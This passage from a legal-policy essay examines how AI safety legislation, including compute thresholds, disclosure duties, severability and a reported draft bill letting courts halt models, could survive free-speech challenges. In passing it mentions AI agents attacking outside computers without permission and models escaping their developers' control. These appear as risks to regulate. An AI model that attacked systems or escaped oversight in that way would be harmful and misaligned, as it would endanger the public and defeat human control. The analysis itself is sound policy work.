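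A threshold that misses some dangerous models can survive intermediate scrutiny, because the government doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once, but the same gap would help a challenger under strict scrutiny. A developer whose model used slightly more than 10^26 operations would ask why it must comply when a competitor's equally capable model doesn't. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of those competitors but also burden developers of models that pose little danger.

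A legislature can reduce this problem by having the threshold trigger only a duty to test, and basing any stricter duties on what the tests show a model can do. An imprecise measure is easier to justify when it imposes a small burden. However, nobody would have to test a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer above it would have a reason to test less rigorously.

Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs use it to set voluntary limits. Like computing power, pretraining loss doesn't depend on a model's opinions. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A legal limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to make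 models more capable in ways that loss doesn't measure.

Any threshold will need updating. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Removing that power left officials less discretion to abuse but made the law slower to correct. If a federal agency tried to make such changes, Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on an issue of great importance.

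### Findings and factual disclosures

A legislature should state why it needs each duty and cite evidence. Findings made before the law passed helped the government in *Turner*, the cable case, and *Holder*, the terrorism case. But the Supreme Court said in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978) that deference to a legislature's findings can't limit a court's own inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake.

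The law's findings should therefore match the evidence. Congress could cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests to support a finding that AI agents have attacked outside computers without permission. A finding that chatbots make biological attacks easy would be easy to challenge, because the main laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners. Congress could more safely find that models improve people's plans for such attacks and that their effect on laboratory work is uncertain. Gathering evidence takes time, and developers can release many models while a committee holds hearings. A temporary law would let Congress act on early evidence and decide later whether to renew it.

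Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators writing disclosure rules to require facts rather than judgments, to connect those facts to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They cite a local ordinance that required stores to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2019 under *Zauderer*, the lenient test for disclosure rules, even though people disagreed about the danger.

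An AI law could similarly require a developer to publish which tests it ran, when it ran them and how the model scored. A court is more likely to block a requirement to explain how the model might contribute to a catastrophe, because that explanation is a forecast. But the forecast may be what the public most needs, and a developer that chose easy tests could publish scores that are accurate but misleadingly reassuring. Legislators who want both requirements should put them in separate sections, so that the first can survive if a court blocks the second.

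### Separate duties and *Moody*

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives legislators another reason to separate duties. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas social media laws before the laws took effect. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused mainly on feeds such as Facebook's and hadn't considered direct messages, or whether the laws also covered services such as Venmo and Uber.

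A court facing a facial challenge must now work out everything the law covers before it decides whether the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. An AI company would find it hard to show that they do if a duty covered agents that control machinery as well as chatbots that write essays.

Even after *Moody*, a court can block a clause entirely if it has the same defect wherever it applies. Weeks after that decision, the Ninth Circuit kept part of California's children's privacy law blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The law required companies to file a report, and every company that filed one would have had to give its opinion on harmful content, so the court could reject the reporting requirement as a whole. The court lifted the block on much of the rest of the law because the trial judge hadn't analyzed those provisions closely enough. *Moody* also gives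 little protection to a licensing law with vague standards, which a company can usually challenge before applying for a license.

A severability clause directs courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on robocalls to cell phones, which Congress had amended to exempt calls that collected government debts. The exemption favored speech on one subject, so the Court removed it and kept the ban, which still applied to the political consultants who had sued. The case also shows that adding an exemption can create a speech problem in a law that didn't have one.

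This works only if each duty makes sense alone. Courts could strike down a rule on chatbot answers and leave in place a duty to train the people who guard model weights. If they struck down a required test, though, the penalty for failing it would fall too. Congress can also write a fallback. In 1985, it gave the power to order budget cuts to an official whom it could remove, and it included a second procedure in case courts rejected the first. The Supreme Court rejected the first a year later. An AI law could likewise provide that if courts reject a government veto over releases, developers must still test and report.

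Severability can backfire in a federal law that overrides state laws. If a court struck down the federal duties but kept the ban on state rules, developers would have to follow neither the federal duties nor the state rules. Congress should make the ban on each kind of state rule expire if courts strike down the federal duty that replaced that kind of rule.

### Licenses, evaluators and court orders

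The choice of who can stop a release affects both the speech risk and the chance of stopping a dangerous model in time.

| Who decides | Speech risk if courts protect models | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses each release | Highest, because officials can stop speech in advance | Lowest, if the agency is competent |
| An outside evaluator who reports but can't block | Lower, though compelled reports raise objections | A developer can release despite a bad report |
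| A court that blocks a model on proof of danger | Still a prior restraint, but with a judge deciding | The proof may come too late |

A draft federal bill combines the last two. Politico published it on October 16, 2026, and reported that Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations and require outside evaluations every 180 days. One federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The "Findings" section is empty, so the draft still lacks the explanation a court would look for first.

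The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to bring the case, and no other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay their evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

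This blocking power is narrower than the one Anthropic publicly proposed in June. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted the government to be able to block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks, and its list of risks also included AI that accelerates AI development.

Safety advocates called the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the court would decide every issue "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.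 Calvin and Bullock both preferred stronger rules, and Hashim favored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that sets standards for evaluators.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the proposal to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that officials should be able to take a model down and defend the decision in court soon afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone.

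Free speech law explains only some of the draft's weaknesses. The requirement of imminent danger resembles the standard in the Pentagon Papers case, so it would help the law survive if a court treated the release of a model as speech. If courts don't, Congress would have given up safety for no legal benefit. The First Amendment doesn't require self-certified evaluators, since a rule about their qualifications and independence doesn't regulate a model's answers. It also doesn't stop Congress from telling judges to weigh the harm on both sides.

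Mowshowitz's proposal could also fit within the *Freedman* safeguards if the first suspension lasted only a few days and the government then had to prove its case. Officials should still notify the developer. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a 10-day order against a white supremacist group's rallies because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group.

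### Why an independent regulator is harder to create

Some people who fear political abuse would give the decision to an independent commission whose members the president can't fire over a disagreement. The Supreme Court made that much harder on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can't protect members of any commission from at-will firing if the commission writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf.

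On the same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition." A new AI commission would have no such history. The ruling doesn't prevent states from creating independent regulators under their own constitutions.

Congress can still require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, before a commission acts. A deadlock would keep models off the market if the law requires them to be licensed, but it would allow a dangerous model to be released if the government must act to block it.

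*Slaughter* strengthens the argument for having judges decide, since they have life tenure. But a president who controls the Commerce Department could still refuse to bring a case against a friendly company or bring a weak one against a critic. A judge could reject the weak case, but judges can't bring cases themselves. Letting state attorneys general sue too would reduce that risk, but the Anthropic draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

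### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a bill begins with this sentence:

> No developer may release an AI model that the Secretary of Commerce considers likely to produce dangerous content.

"Dangerous content" could mean a bomb recipe or an argument against vaccines, so a court would probably find the clause vague and far too broad. The first change replaces the phrase with a specific harm:

> No developer may release an AI model that the Secretary of Commerce considers likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths.

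An official could no longer use the clause against an offensive joke, but could still claim that a model's opinions about vaccines cost lives. The next version removes that objection by naming what the model must be able to do:

> No developer may release an AI model that the Secretary of Commerce considers able to cause more than 50 deaths by attacking computers without human direction, or by giving specific, usable help with a biological weapon.

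The clause now misses chemical weapons, which the sponsors could add if they have evidence. A developer could still object that its model repeats public information, and that the Secretary decides alone. The final version answers both objections and separates the two dangers:

> (a) No developer may release an AI model that can cause more than 50 deaths by attacking computers without human direction. (b) No developer may release an AI model that gives specific, usable help with a biological weapon that can cause more than 50 deaths. This does not apply if substantially similar help is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. (c) The Secretary may delay a release for 10 days after notifying the developer. Any longer delay requires a court order, for which the Secretary must prove a violation of (a) or (b). The court must rule within 30 days. (d) No official may consider a model's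 opinions in enforcing this section. (e) If a court holds (a) or (b) invalid, the other remains in force.

A dangerous model could reach the public if the Secretary missed the 10-day limit or couldn't prove the danger within 30 days. Subsection (b) is also still open to challenge because it restricts the information a model gives people. If a court applied strict scrutiny and found the biological evidence too weak, the government could no longer enforce (b) but could still use (a) to stop a model that attacks hospitals.
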